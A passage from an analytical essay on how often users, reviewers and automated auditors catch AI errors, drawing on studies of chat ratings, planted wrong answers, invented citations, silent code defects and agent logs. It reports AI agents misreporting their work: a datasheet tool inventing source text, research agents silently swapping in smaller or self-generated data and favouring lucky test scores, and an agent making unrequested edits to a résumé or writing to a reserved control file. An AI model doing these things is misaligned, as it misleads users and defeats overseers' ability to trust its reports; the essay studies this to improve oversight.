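One remedy is to ask users how a conversation went. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) gave 26 college students a browser extension for submitting their ChatGPT conversations and reporting what they had wanted and how it went. Over two weeks, the researchers collected 194 usable conversations. They counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's comments or rating indicated that she hadn't reached her goal, which was the case in 23.1 percent. Average satisfaction was still 4.19 out of 5, so a developer who saw only the ratings would have had little idea that so many conversations had failed. Conversations with several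 messages failed 2.5 times as often as those with one, which suggests that many people who stop after one answer do so because it was good enough.

The students were much more forgiving of some failures than of others. On average, they rated conversations with factual errors 3.57 and conversations in which ChatGPT had misread the request 2.80, probably because they had only partly noticed the factual errors. The complaints that Hong and colleagues studied show a similar pattern. Verbosity, misread intent and incomplete work made up 63.8 percent of the cases, and factual errors only 6.8 percent.

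This would be expected if users notice an answer that misses the point more readily than a false one, but also if false answers were less common. The student sample is small, and its participants chose which conversations to submit. Neither study can include errors that users never noticed, so both give a lower bound on factual errors.

### Ratings

Most chatbots let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but very few people do. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 professional developers who used an internal coding assistant at Google. Over nine weeks, the developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6 percent. They rated at least one answer in 2 percent of conversations. Ratings were this rare even though the developers were experts in a subject where mistakes are often easy to notice, and worked for the company that built the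 tool.

The researchers then had a language model judge the tone of each message the developers wrote. This produced a signal in about 8 percent of turns, more than 13 times as many as the ratings did, and about seven in eight of those signals were negative. The method matched human judgment in 75 percent of a test sample. It detects dissatisfied users, but Nam and colleagues acknowledge that a user may be satisfied with a plausible answer that is subtly incorrect. Detecting dissatisfaction more accurately would not reveal such errors.

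The few ratings that exist are mostly positive. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, about three quarters of ratings from October and November 2024 were thumbs-up. According to the study, people who rate are a self-selected group, and the answers they rate may differ from the rest.

Ratings may be least useful for the most serious cases. Participants in a study of feedback tools, *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), readily used the thumbs buttons for an unhelpful or irrelevant answer. When they considered a problem potentially harmful, some skipped the buttons and searched the menus for a way to report it or contact customer support. Users who can't find one may give up on reporting a problem they noticed.

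### Where users push back

Differences between domains are more informative than the overall share because they bear on the premise that users notice fewer failures where checking takes more effort. Potts and Sudhof assigned each conversation a domain and calculated which kinds of failure occurred in each domain more often than expected, given how common the domain and the failure are. Among the ten most frequent domains, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. Silent mismatches were associated with creative writing and, less strongly, design. Confidence traps were associated with domains that involve factual knowledge.

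Potts and Sudhof attribute the software result to code being easy to verify and to many of its users being experts who can spot mistakes and like to talk back. The first explanation supports the premise, but the second does so only partly, because a willingness to talk back affects whether users report mistakes, not whether they notice them. Programmers may also exchange more messages with the model, which would give them more chances to complain. The measure can exaggerate small differences, and the contrasts are weaker in the plain percentages, though they point the same way.

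*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) comes closest to a check on newer conversations. It analyzes 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message. The pairs come from WildChat, up to July 2025, and from ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, up to October 2025. When the answer contained something checkable and the user engaged with it, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7 percent of cases, and continued without doing so in the rest.

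The other 71.3 percent can't all be counted as missed errors, because the study didn't assess whether those answers were right, and many presumably were. Some users will also have checked elsewhere. But the pattern by subject resembles the one in the older data. Biswas and Lin looked at the tenth of longer conversations in which users questioned the most answers. This group included 14.0 percent of conversations that began with a request for technical help, 12.4 percent of those that began with a request for information, and 5.2 percent of those that began with a request for writing, so programmers are not the only users who push back.

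The same study suggests why a confident answer can be hard to question from within the chat. Software detected an appeal to research, experts, reports or some other outside authority in 31.9 percent of answers, but only 1.33 percent contained a web address. After a correction for false detections, appeals to authority were still about 16 times as common as web addresses. The exported conversations may have lost some links that users saw. Without a link, a user who wanted to check a claim had to find the source or ask the model that had just made the claim.

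Polished work may get less scrutiny than conversation. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026, all with several exchanges. In 12.3 percent of them, Claude produced an artifact such as an app, a document or code. Users in those conversations were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 9.7 points more likely to refine the work over several rounds. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

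The last result is striking because users who refined their work were generally more likely to question the reasoning (5.6 times as likely as users who didn't). Anthropic suggests that users may see less need to question work that looks finished, but it also offers less worrying explanations. Factual precision may matter less for a page layout than for a legal analysis, and people may test an app by running it, which leaves no trace in the chat. The differences are modest and the data are correlational, so they are consistent with polish discouraging checking but don't establish it.

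### Newer models

To test whether newer models fail less often, Potts and Sudhof had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 answer 2,000 prompts from one-message WildChat conversations. The original answers, from the much older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had failed in 41.7 percent of cases, while the newer models failed in under 10 percent. Most of the newer models' failures were again invisible.

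The improvement is larger than the researchers had expected. In the earlier version of the paper, they had Claude Opus examine 1,044 failed conversations and estimated that 91 percent involved the dynamics of the interaction, such as answering an ambiguous request without asking what the user meant, and that 94 percent of those would persist with a more capable model. By those estimates, more than four fifths of the failures should have remained, but less than a quarter did in the re-run.

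Some of the improvement could be explained by the annotator, Claude Opus 4.6, which may have missed a larger share of the newer models' errors. It was much stronger than GPT-4, so it could easily catch GPT-4's mistakes, but it had no such advantage over the newer models, one of which was Opus 4.6 itself. If Opus 4.6 has learned something false, it may include the false claim in an answer and then fail to mark it as an error.

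The re-run used prompts from conversations that users had left in 2023 or 2024, so no user received the new answers or could object to them. The finding that failures "stay invisible" therefore adds almost nothing. The re-run is evidence of how often newer models fail, but it can't show whether users now notice a larger or smaller share of the failures.

Sonnet 4.6 answered without asking for needed clarification in 21.7 percent of cases, down from 39.5 percent for the original models, and made unstated assumptions in 10.0 percent, down from 15.8 percent. But the share of answers that gave users more than they had asked for rose from 17.2 to 27.9 percent. Longer answers take longer to read and contain more claims that could be wrong, so checking an answer may have become more work even as answers got better.

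Measuring visibility for current models would require recent conversations in which real users could reply. Ideally, experts would check the answers and someone would ask the users what they had noticed. Potts and Sudhof expect that researchers outside the companies will struggle to get a steady supply of such conversations.

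## Wrong answers in subjects the user does not know

A chat transcript can't show whether a user believed a wrong answer if the user never commented on it. Experiments give better evidence because researchers plant the wrong answers and see who accepts them. The results show how well people catch false answers, whether those answers would come from error or misbehavior in real use, but not how often models give them.

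People mostly ask about things they don't know. A cardiologist rarely needs to ask a chatbot what a common heart drug does, and she would spot a mistake in the answer. Her patient has more reason to ask but no knowledge to check the answer against.

People may also not realize how little they know. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues wrote 30 two-choice questions, half of them about physics. In a trial run, 90 students got 47 percent right, slightly worse than guessing, but their average confidence was 64 percent. The researchers looked for questions that many people get wrong, so the students were probably not this overconfident in general. But on these questions, their confidence gave them little warning that they needed help.

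### Trust without feedback

In the main experiments, each participant answered the questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model, before giving a final answer. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. Never arguing for the right answer resembles misbehavior more than error, because the participants wanted that answer and the model argued against it on purpose.

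When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the always-right model 67 percent of the time and the always-wrong model 21 percent. Without that feedback, the always-right model persuaded them 38 percent of the time and the always-wrong model 48 percent. Jones and colleagues conclude that the two models were equally persuasive without feedback, so participants apparently couldn't tell them apart, and the higher figure for the always-wrong model doesn't mean that people prefer bad advice.

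Participants tended to trust the model from the start, and their trust fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. Ordinary users get little such evidence in subjects they don't know. Suppose a model answers 2 percent of a user's questions wrongly and she finds out about one wrong answer in ten. She learns of one mistake in every 500 questions. If the error rate falls to 1 percent, she is better off, but she gets half as much evidence that the model can be wrong.

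Pratik Verma, head of the AI company Okahu, considers systems that are mostly right but sometimes wrong the most dangerous, according to a Wall Street Journal report retold by the Bulgarian business site Investor.bg. He reasons that people at least know not to trust a system that is always wrong. The experiments suggest that this is too optimistic, since participants without feedback did not recognize the always-wrong model.

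True claims had no general advantage in these conversations either. Advisers were more persuasive with true claims than with false ones only when the participant had been very confident in her initial answer. Someone with little idea of the answer apparently couldn't rely on finding the better argument more persuasive.

### Cues that stand in for knowledge

People who can't judge the content of an answer look at its other features. Among the engineering students Shoufan and Esmaeil surveyed, some distrusted answers that were too general, while others distrusted answers that were too detailed or used big words for something simple. Many correct answers have one of these features, and a well-written false answer may have none of them. Several students had noticed that the model could sound confident and clear while being wrong.

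A model's confidence can also affect users' confidence in themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomized experiment by Li and colleagues in which participants' confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed high even after the AI was gone. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who receive AI advice are less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate.

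In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied the effect of a chatbot's friendly tone. They asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country comes second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 displayed an answer to each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. Some participants got a neutral chatbot, and the others got a warm one that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" Everyone could use other websites and chatbots, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

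When the chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one. The researchers stress that this effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers. But the estimate for right answers was almost as large (0.66, compared with 0.72 for wrong ones), so warmth may simply make people agree more with both.

Both right and wrong answers came with working links to sources. The links may have reassured participants, but they hardly ever opened them. Of the pages they visited outside AI tools, only about 1 percent were ones the chatbot had linked to. Participants rated their familiarity with the topics at about 2 out of 7, yet their average confidence in their answers was between 7 and 8 out of 10 for every question, including the one that most of them got wrong.

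Evidence is more useful when a layperson can follow it. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a product manager who asks Google's Gemini where an online shop's international mobile customers run into difficulties. Gemini singles out South Africa and answers that the main loss there comes between adding an item to the cart and starting to pay, where 31.3 percent of users leave. That figure is the difference between the 67.3 percent of all South African mobile visitors who added an item and the 36 percent who went on to the checkout. The manager could easily take it to be the share of people with something in their cart who left, which was 46.5 percent. Gemini offers to show the code behind its number, but she can't program.

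Law and colleagues built a tool that explains in plain words how a number was calculated when the user points at it. They tested it in two experiments with 90 participants each. In the first, every claim was correct, and participants judged the claims more accurate when they saw the steps than when they had no explanation. In the second, some claims contained errors, and participants judged these claims less accurate when they saw the steps than when they saw code or no explanation. The tool moved judgments in the right direction both times, though the experiments measured perceived accuracy, which isn't exactly the same as catching an error. The tool works for claims that rest on a short calculation, but many medical or legal answers don't rest on one.

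### Errors that anyone could check

People also accept wrong answers that they could have checked without special knowledge. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from handing a defined task to a tool such as a calculator. They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants.

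The participants solved puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions often prompt a quick wrong answer. In one classic question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. People can check the answer in a few seconds with simple addition.

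Participants could ask a chatbot for help with puzzles and did so more than half the time. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, participants with a chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than those without one when its answers were right, and 15 points less accurate when they were wrong. Using the chatbot also raised participants' confidence, even after errors.

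Under these conditions, relying on the chatbot can still be a good bet. If it is right with probability *p*, the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, is

*25p − 15(1 − p) = 40p − 15*

This is positive whenever the chatbot is right more than 37.5 percent of the time. At 95 percent, users would gain 23 points on average if they responded to a more reliable chatbot in the same way. "Surrender" is therefore a harsh word for a habit that often helps users. But the same habit also leads them to accept the remaining errors, which are the ones the observed record would need to include.

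In another of the experiments, participants were paid for correct answers and got feedback on each puzzle. Wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered their accuracy. The difference in tasks may explain why Jones and colleagues found a large effect of feedback. People can learn from feedback that an adviser is always wrong, but when the adviser is only sometimes wrong, feedback on the last answer doesn't help them judge whether to believe the next one.

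A low verification cost therefore helps only people who have a reason to look.

### Invented citations and misread sources

Shoufan and Esmaeil attribute the students' many complaints about citations to detection bias, because a student can easily check whether a source exists but needs to know the subject to recognize flawed reasoning. They explain the many reports about coding the same way, since the students studied computer engineering and could run the code. The survey can't confirm either explanation.

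Suppose a model drafts a legal brief and cites a court decision that doesn't exist. Someone with no legal training can search for the name in a legal database and find nothing, a check that takes a minute or two and is nearly conclusive. Now suppose the decision exists, with the right court and date, but the judges rejected the argument for which the brief cites it. The same search finds the decision, so the brief looks more reliable after the check than before. To catch the error, someone has to read the decision, understand which parts matter and perhaps find out whether a later ruling changed it.

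Courts are unusually good at exposing invented citations. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material in filings, typically citations to nonexistent cases. The opposing side benefits from finding such a citation and can look it up, and the judge may describe it in a public ruling. A nonexistent case is also strong evidence that a chatbot was used. A misread decision is harder to find, and harder to attribute to a model because lawyers were overstating real precedents long before chatbots existed. The number of invented citations in the database therefore can't show whether misread sources are rare or common.

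A model that searches the web may invent fewer sources, but it can still misread real ones. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the chatbot could search the web, yet it sometimes answered "French Guiana" when asked which country has the most forest per person. The answer is wrong because French Guiana is a French territory, not a country, but a user who looked up the figure would find that it does have the most forest per person.

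### Where expertise helps

People know their own lives well enough to notice when an AI gets them wrong. Investor.bg relays the case of Vanessa Culver, who asked Claude to add keywords to the top of her résumé. Claude also replaced her university with a different one, deleted her master's degree and changed the chronology of several jobs, none of which she had asked for. She noticed because she knew where she had studied, but a recruiter reading the same résumé would have had no reason to doubt it.

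Users who know that something is wrong may still mistake the cause. Chad Olson's Gemini-based assistant told him about a family gathering he didn't remember and emails from people he had never heard of. He concluded that it was showing him a stranger's mailbox and tried to report a privacy breach to Google. According to Google, the senders didn't exist and Gemini had made everything up. If his complaint had been the only evidence, the case might have been recorded as a data leak.

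Professional expertise helps less than one might expect when the error is a mismatch between a claim and its evidence. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, recruited 20 data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers at a large technology company. Without using AI, the participants reviewed a plan for analyzing how employees' use of Microsoft's Copilot assistant related to the time they spent on meetings and email, and then reviewed the finished analysis. The researchers had planted eight defects, five in both documents and three only in the finished analysis.

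| Planted defect | Caught in either document (of 20) | Caught in the finished analysis (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated in the text** | | |
| Leaves out employees who didn't use Copilot | 14 | 5 |
| Measures use in only one way | 12 | 8 |
| Compares departments but not seniority levels | 12 | 9 |
| Presents correlations to managers as a bar chart | 8 | 4 |
| Treats any correlation above 0.3 as a conclusion | 5 | 2 |
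| **Requires checking a claim against its evidence** | | |
| Chart scale makes near-zero correlations look very different | 3 | 3 |
| Code doesn't do what the text describes | 0 | 0 |
| Text never says that the correlations were almost zero | 0 | 0 |

The fairest comparison uses the last column, because participants had two chances to catch the first five defects. In the finished analysis, the 20 participants caught 28 of 100 possible instances of the five defects stated in the text, and 3 of 60 possible instances of the other three. The last defect wasn't technically difficult to catch. The output showed correlations of about −0.005, or practically no relationship, but the text explained only what a high or a negative correlation would mean. To catch the defect, a reader had to look at the number and notice that the text never mentioned it.

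Some participants may have seen a defect and thought it too minor to write down. This is most likely for the mismatch between code and text, which concerned unused columns and a missing cleaning step. The sample is also small and comes from one company. Ma and colleagues present their results as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

In the main task, the same participants used an AI agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data didn't record who had left, as stated in the instructions. Without guidance, the agent tended to make up this information using a rule, such as marking people who worked a lot in the evenings as likely to leave. It then trained the model to predict those marks from the same data on working hours. The model appeared to be more than 90 percent accurate because it had recovered the agent's rule, but it had learned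 nothing about why people quit.

Eleven of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model had this flaw in their work, and none of the 11 noticed it. They included 4 of the 6 experts in data analysis and 7 of the 9 novices. The only two participants who recognized or avoided the problem were data scientists. Participants who had said beforehand that they trusted AI more were more confident in their results, but their work was no better.

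Expertise seems to help mainly when people use it. The experts understood their own analyses better than the novices did, scoring 51 percent on average compared with 22 percent, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them handed the whole job to several agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Careful work was also slower. Participants with a high understanding score completed an average of 30 percent of the required work in the half hour they had, compared with 76 percent for the others.

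A similar limit may apply in medicine. Shoufan and Esmaeil cite a study in which medical trainees detected AI hallucinations with 55 percent accuracy overall and 44.2 percent in complex cases, where a patient would most need help. These trainees knew much more about medicine than most patients do.

Yazan and colleagues found that when the chatbot was wrong, participants who considered themselves more familiar with the topic were less likely to give the right answer. Participants who knew more about how chatbots work were more likely to get it right. They didn't check more often than others, so perhaps they were better at judging what they found.

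### Checking with a search or a second model

Users can check a chatbot's answer by looking it up or asking another chatbot. In the same experiment, 82 of the 199 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions, but 63 didn't do so for any. Whether they checked depended mainly on the person, and people who trusted chatbots checked less. Participants were not detectably more likely to check wrong answers than right ones.

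They did visit more websites when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. This suspicion helped them reject wrong answers, but it also made them reject right ones, and it was associated with slightly lower accuracy overall.

Visiting more websites didn't predict better answers either. This is partly because the researchers chose the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. For the question about plant biodiversity, the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela, and Wikipedia's article on megadiverse countries also ranked Venezuela above Colombia, the correct answer. Another question was when a country first recognized internet access as a basic human right. The researchers count France in 2009 as correct and Estonia in 2000 as wrong, but acknowledge that this depends on a fine point of legal wording. Searching would probably help more with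 everyday questions.

Questions like these could still come to make up a larger share of what models get wrong. The researchers had planned to take all their questions from a collection that earlier chatbots had failed on, but current models answered most of those correctly, so the researchers had to write new ones for which sources conflict or a detail is easy to miss. If developers mainly eliminate the errors that a quick search exposes, a growing share of the remaining errors will be ones that also appear in the search results.

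Earlier research is mixed on whether searching helps people judge what they read. Yazan and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which participants answered medical questions and could consult other sources. Those who had an AI and also searched the web followed the AI less blindly and became more accurate, but people with access to the AI still did worse overall than those without it. In five experiments by Aslett and colleagues, searching online for a false or misleading news story made people 18 to 22 percent more likely to rate it as true. A study cited by Shoufan and Esmaeil found that users with access to search results were significantly better at detecting hallucinations.

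Yazan and colleagues suggest checking a chatbot's answer with other AI tools, but the results give little evidence that this helps people correct a wrong answer. Participants who consulted more AI sources, such as other chatbots or the AI summaries in search engines, gave more accurate answers. But the same person did no better on questions for which they used more of these sources than usual, so the difference may lie in the kind of person who uses several AI tools. The association was also clear only when the first chatbot was right. When it was wrong, the estimate was about a fifth as large and could easily be due to chance.

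A user can catch one model's errors by comparing its answers with a second model's, but only where the second model doesn't make the same errors. Suppose two models each get 10 of 100 questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the second model will be right on about 9 of the 10 questions the first gets wrong, and the user will see a disagreement on each of those 9. But if both models rely on the same misleading sources and give the same wrong answer to 6 questions, the comparison exposes only 4 of the first model's errors. The other 6 look more trustworthy than before because the two models agree on them.

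Asking the same model again is an even less independent check. Of the students' comments about verification, 30 percent described doing this, for example by repeating the question or asking how confident the model was. A changing answer is a warning sign, but a model that has learned a false claim may repeat it every time.

Two novices in the study by Ma and colleagues used AI to check their work. One had agents criticize each other, and the other asked the agent whether the analysis met all the requirements. Neither discovered that the prediction model had only recovered the agent's own rule.

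The researchers used a model from another company, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, to help grade the participants' work, and their instructions to it described this flaw in detail. The human graders accepted 145 of its 160 scores, but most of their corrections concerned this flaw, which the model had sometimes missed. The novice who asked about the requirements had given the agent much less guidance. His analysis contained everything on the list, so even a perfectly reliable checker could have answered yes.

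## Steps in agent logs that nobody reads

When an AI agent finishes a task, the user usually gets the work and a short report. In the report, the agent might write that it analyzed three years of sales and that all checks passed. The agent's log contains the steps it took, often hundreds. The model writes the report, but the program that runs the agent records most of the log automatically, so the log can include steps that the report omits or misdescribes.

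A user may need no expertise to find such a step, as with the tax agent that never asked about childcare costs. But she has to either suspect something first or read the whole log.

### How a report comes to differ from the log

An agent can skip a step that its answer implies it took. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) describes a tool at the chipmaker Infineon that looks up technical values in datasheets, which are manufacturers' specifications for their components. During development, one model returned the right values without opening any datasheets, along with source text it had invented. The usual test for such a tool compares the value with the datasheet, so these runs passed. Someone discovered the problem while reading a log.

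The cause was a setting that kept answers in a fixed format and also stopped this model from calling tools, so the skipped step was a technical fault. The invented source text is harder to excuse because it misstated where the values came from, though the setting left the model no way to do the work properly.

Ye and Lin then wrote software that flags runs in which the agent never navigated the datasheet or never made the calls needed for a second look. It raised no false alarms on 207 sound runs and caught all 50 faults that the researchers planted, but those faults were exactly the missing calls it looks for. A log can prove that an agent never opened a document, but if the agent did open it, the log is much weaker evidence that the answer came from there.

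An agent can also work on data other than what the user supplied. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out research projects from first idea to finished paper. The researchers gave both systems a classification puzzle and secretly reversed 20 or 30 percent of the answers in the test data. A method that had learned the puzzle perfectly would score only about 80 or 70 percent, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had looked at the test answers.

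Over 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 100 percent three times and 97.48 percent once. In these four runs, it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had generated itself, rather than peeking at the test data, and its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory used only part of the data in one run and made its own in another. The reason recorded in the log was to speed up training or prototyping, but neither paper disclosed the change. Human programmers often try their code on a small sample first too. The problem is that the papers presented the results as if they came from the full data.

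Users can catch some substitutions by comparing the AI's report with their request. In a separate test, the task defined two measures of accuracy, and 16 of 40 runs of The AI Scientist v2 used neither. A user who had asked for those measures could see that they were missing, but couldn't see from the report that a familiar-looking accuracy figure came from the wrong data.

Results chosen after the fact are especially hard to recognize from a report. The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory both try several versions of an experiment and use an internal scoring step to pick one. Luo and colleagues gave that step five candidates whose test scores matched their other results, then reversed the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training results had the best test score. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 picked that candidate in 49 percent of trials, up from zero, and Agent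 Laboratory picked it in 10 percent, up from 1 percent.

The best of many test scores is partly luck. Suppose a system tests 20 methods on 100 yes-or-no questions each, and none of the methods is better than tossing a coin. Each method gets about 50 right on average, but the best of the 20 will typically get about 59. A paper that reports only that method appears to show a modest success, and every number in it can be accurate, but the other 19 attempts are recorded only in the log.

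Errors can also disappear on the way to the user. Wu's personal assistant sent him a nightly digest, but once, for two days in a row, he got only the message "502: Bad Gateway". The original error response showed that a backup provider's free quota had run out, but three programs in succession each passed on less of that response. In another incident, a component couldn't find a file it needed and switched to a mode without filtering. It logged this, but nobody read the entry for five days.

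A weekly review in the same system failed in a more misleading way. When the call to the language model failed, a simple backup program filled the review with leftover headings and still recorded that a model had written it. The result looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks. An ordinary program created this false record, though agents may also oversell their work because of how developers train them.

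An agent can take actions that the user didn't request and that don't show in the finished work. Wu's agent once completed a task and wrote "task complete" notes to a workspace file whose name the surrounding software reserved for control instructions. As a result, the software suppressed every reply to the user for the next 13 hours. The user could notice this side effect because the assistant went silent. If the agent had written to a file that nobody used, or read one it should not have read, the user would have seen only a completed task.

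### The time it takes to read one log

Suppose an agent takes 300 steps, and each adds an average of 200 words of commands, outputs and comments to the log. The log would then be 60,000 words long, about the length of a short novel, and reading it at 240 words a minute would take a little over four hours. It would probably take longer in practice, because most people read code and error messages more slowly than prose.

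A user could save time by reading only what the model wrote. At 40 words per step, that would take her 50 minutes. But she would skip the tool outputs, which contain the error messages, and rely on the model's account of them.

Reading every log is also rarely worth the time. Suppose that one log in 50 contains misbehavior and that a careful reader catches 80 percent of it. She would have to read about 62 logs for each case she found, which would take about 260 hours. For a routine task, she would be better off doing the work herself. But if an agent can move money or delete files, one missed case could do enough harm to justify the reading.

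Agent logs are hard to use mostly because readers don't know what to look for. A specific question makes the search much easier. Someone who wants to know whether the agent opened a datasheet, for example, can search for the file name and find out in seconds.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. One said they didn't follow much of what an agent was doing unless something wasn't working. Another watched YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background. Several judged the work by its visible result, such as whether the program ran. They checked more when the stakes were high, and less when they were in a hurry or the agent had done well before.

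The interviews also include accounts of people approving commands without examining them. Many agents ask for permission before they do something risky, which is supposed to put a person in control. If the user approves a command without reading it, nobody has checked it, but there is still a record that she consented. If the command later causes damage, she may blame herself more than the model and have less reason to report it. The interviews can't show how often people approve commands unread, because the researchers asked participants to recall times when they had accepted output without checking it carefully.

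### Programmers who checked and still missed the defect

Dissanayake and colleagues followed the interviews with an experiment on finished code. All 36 participants knew at least basic Python, and most rated themselves as intermediate programmers. Each used an agent for six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In every round, the agent delivered one correct function, one with an error that made the automated checks fail, and one with a silent defect, which triggers no error message and passes the checks. Participants' code had to pass the checks before they could submit it, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

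In one task, the function had to add up a customer's charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled payments. The agent's version ignored the refunds too. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have revealed the error, because the total should have been zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed it.

Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 attempts in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. The table shows how far they got in all 71 attempts.

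| What happened | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Participant relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Participant checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Participant tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| A test exposed the defect, but the participant didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Participant recognized the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Participant fixed the defect | 28 |

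In 65 of 71 attempts, participants went beyond the study's requirements to check the code, such as by running an example or asking the agent to check its work. The largest group of failures came from checks that could not have exposed the defect. In five attempts, the evidence was on the screen but the participant misread it.

Participants who missed a defect were usually confident. In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30 compared with 4.12 in the first round). Participants fixed the defect in 75 percent of attempts at the billing task and in 8 percent at the hardest one, a timetable function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. Their average confidence was 4.50 on the billing task and 4.08 on the timetable task. A company that asked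 customers whether its agent's work was correct would get similar answers about both functions.

The time people took was more informative than their confidence. They spent 10.8 minutes on average when they noticed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into the repair, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have been enough for the others to notice the defect.

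The improvement in the second round may not carry over to users who simply gain experience with agents. After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three solutions had actually done. One participant had thought all three were correct, learned that one had failed, and checked more thoroughly afterwards. In ordinary work, nobody tells a user that the code she accepted last week contained a silent defect, so the first-round figure of 28 percent is probably closer to what happens there. Practice and differences between the tasks may also explain part of the improvement.

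Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between participants' experience with agents and the number of defects they fixed. The share of silent defects fixed did rise with programming skill, from 17 percent for beginners to 39 percent for intermediate programmers and 57 percent for advanced programmers, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

A visible failure seems to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 attempts when that task came directly after one with a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and the researchers treat the result as suggestive.

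These tasks were in some ways easier than real ones, because each involved a single function that participants could read in full. A defect in a large project, or in step 212 of a log, would be harder to find. But one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and they would check more if the work mattered. The experiment gives good evidence that people can check and still miss a defect, but its percentages depend heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

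### An auditor with and without the log

If people lack the time to read agent logs, a language model might find what they miss. Luo and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash audit research projects from the two AI scientist systems for four flaws: a poor choice of benchmark, test data that leaks into training, misuse of metrics, and results chosen after the fact. For each flaw, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it.

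When the auditor had only the finished paper, it was right 51.4 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Adding the logs and code raised its accuracy to 74.0 percent. It flagged 78.3 percent of the flawed projects, up from 47.0 percent, and wrongly flagged 30.0 percent of the sound ones, down from 44.3 percent.

So the logs and code contained evidence that this auditor couldn't get from the papers. A stronger model might do better with a paper alone, for instance by noticing a suspiciously perfect score. But if the system ran 20 experiments and the paper mentions only one, even a stronger model can't recover the other 19 from the text. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with any paper an AI system produced.

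Even with access to the logs, the auditor missed about 22 percent of all flawed projects and a third of those with results chosen after the fact. Its instructions also described the flaw it was looking for, so someone who reads a log without knowing what might be wrong has a harder task.

The researchers planted leaked test data and misused metrics by hand because these flaws were rare or absent in what the systems produced on their own. To plant a leak, they changed the code and then altered the logs to match. Detection accuracy rose the most for leaks, from 45.5 to 80.0 percent, but planted leaks may have been easier to find than natural ones.

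False alarms become a larger problem when flaws are less common than in the test. Suppose 50 of 1,000 projects have a certain flaw. At the measured rates, the auditor would flag 39 of them, along with 285 of the 950 projects without it. Only 12 percent of its warnings would be right, and someone would have to check all 324 flagged projects to find the 39. Newer models can probably do better than this one from 2025, but when flaws are rare, any auditor that isn't very precise will raise many false alarms.

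Logs can also be wrong. Wu's system ran hundreds of automated checks on itself, but for months 67 of them did nothing because the program that ran them looked for their code in the wrong place. Each time, it found an empty instruction, executed it without an error and recorded a pass. Even a person who read every line of the log would have seen 67 successful checks. Wu discovered the fault only when he broke something to test a new check and the check didn't fail.

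### Work that passes its tests

Even when the tests run properly and the agent reports them accurately, the work can have a serious flaw that the tests don't cover. Security flaws are a typical case, because tests mostly check that a program handles normal input correctly, while attackers use input that nobody expected.

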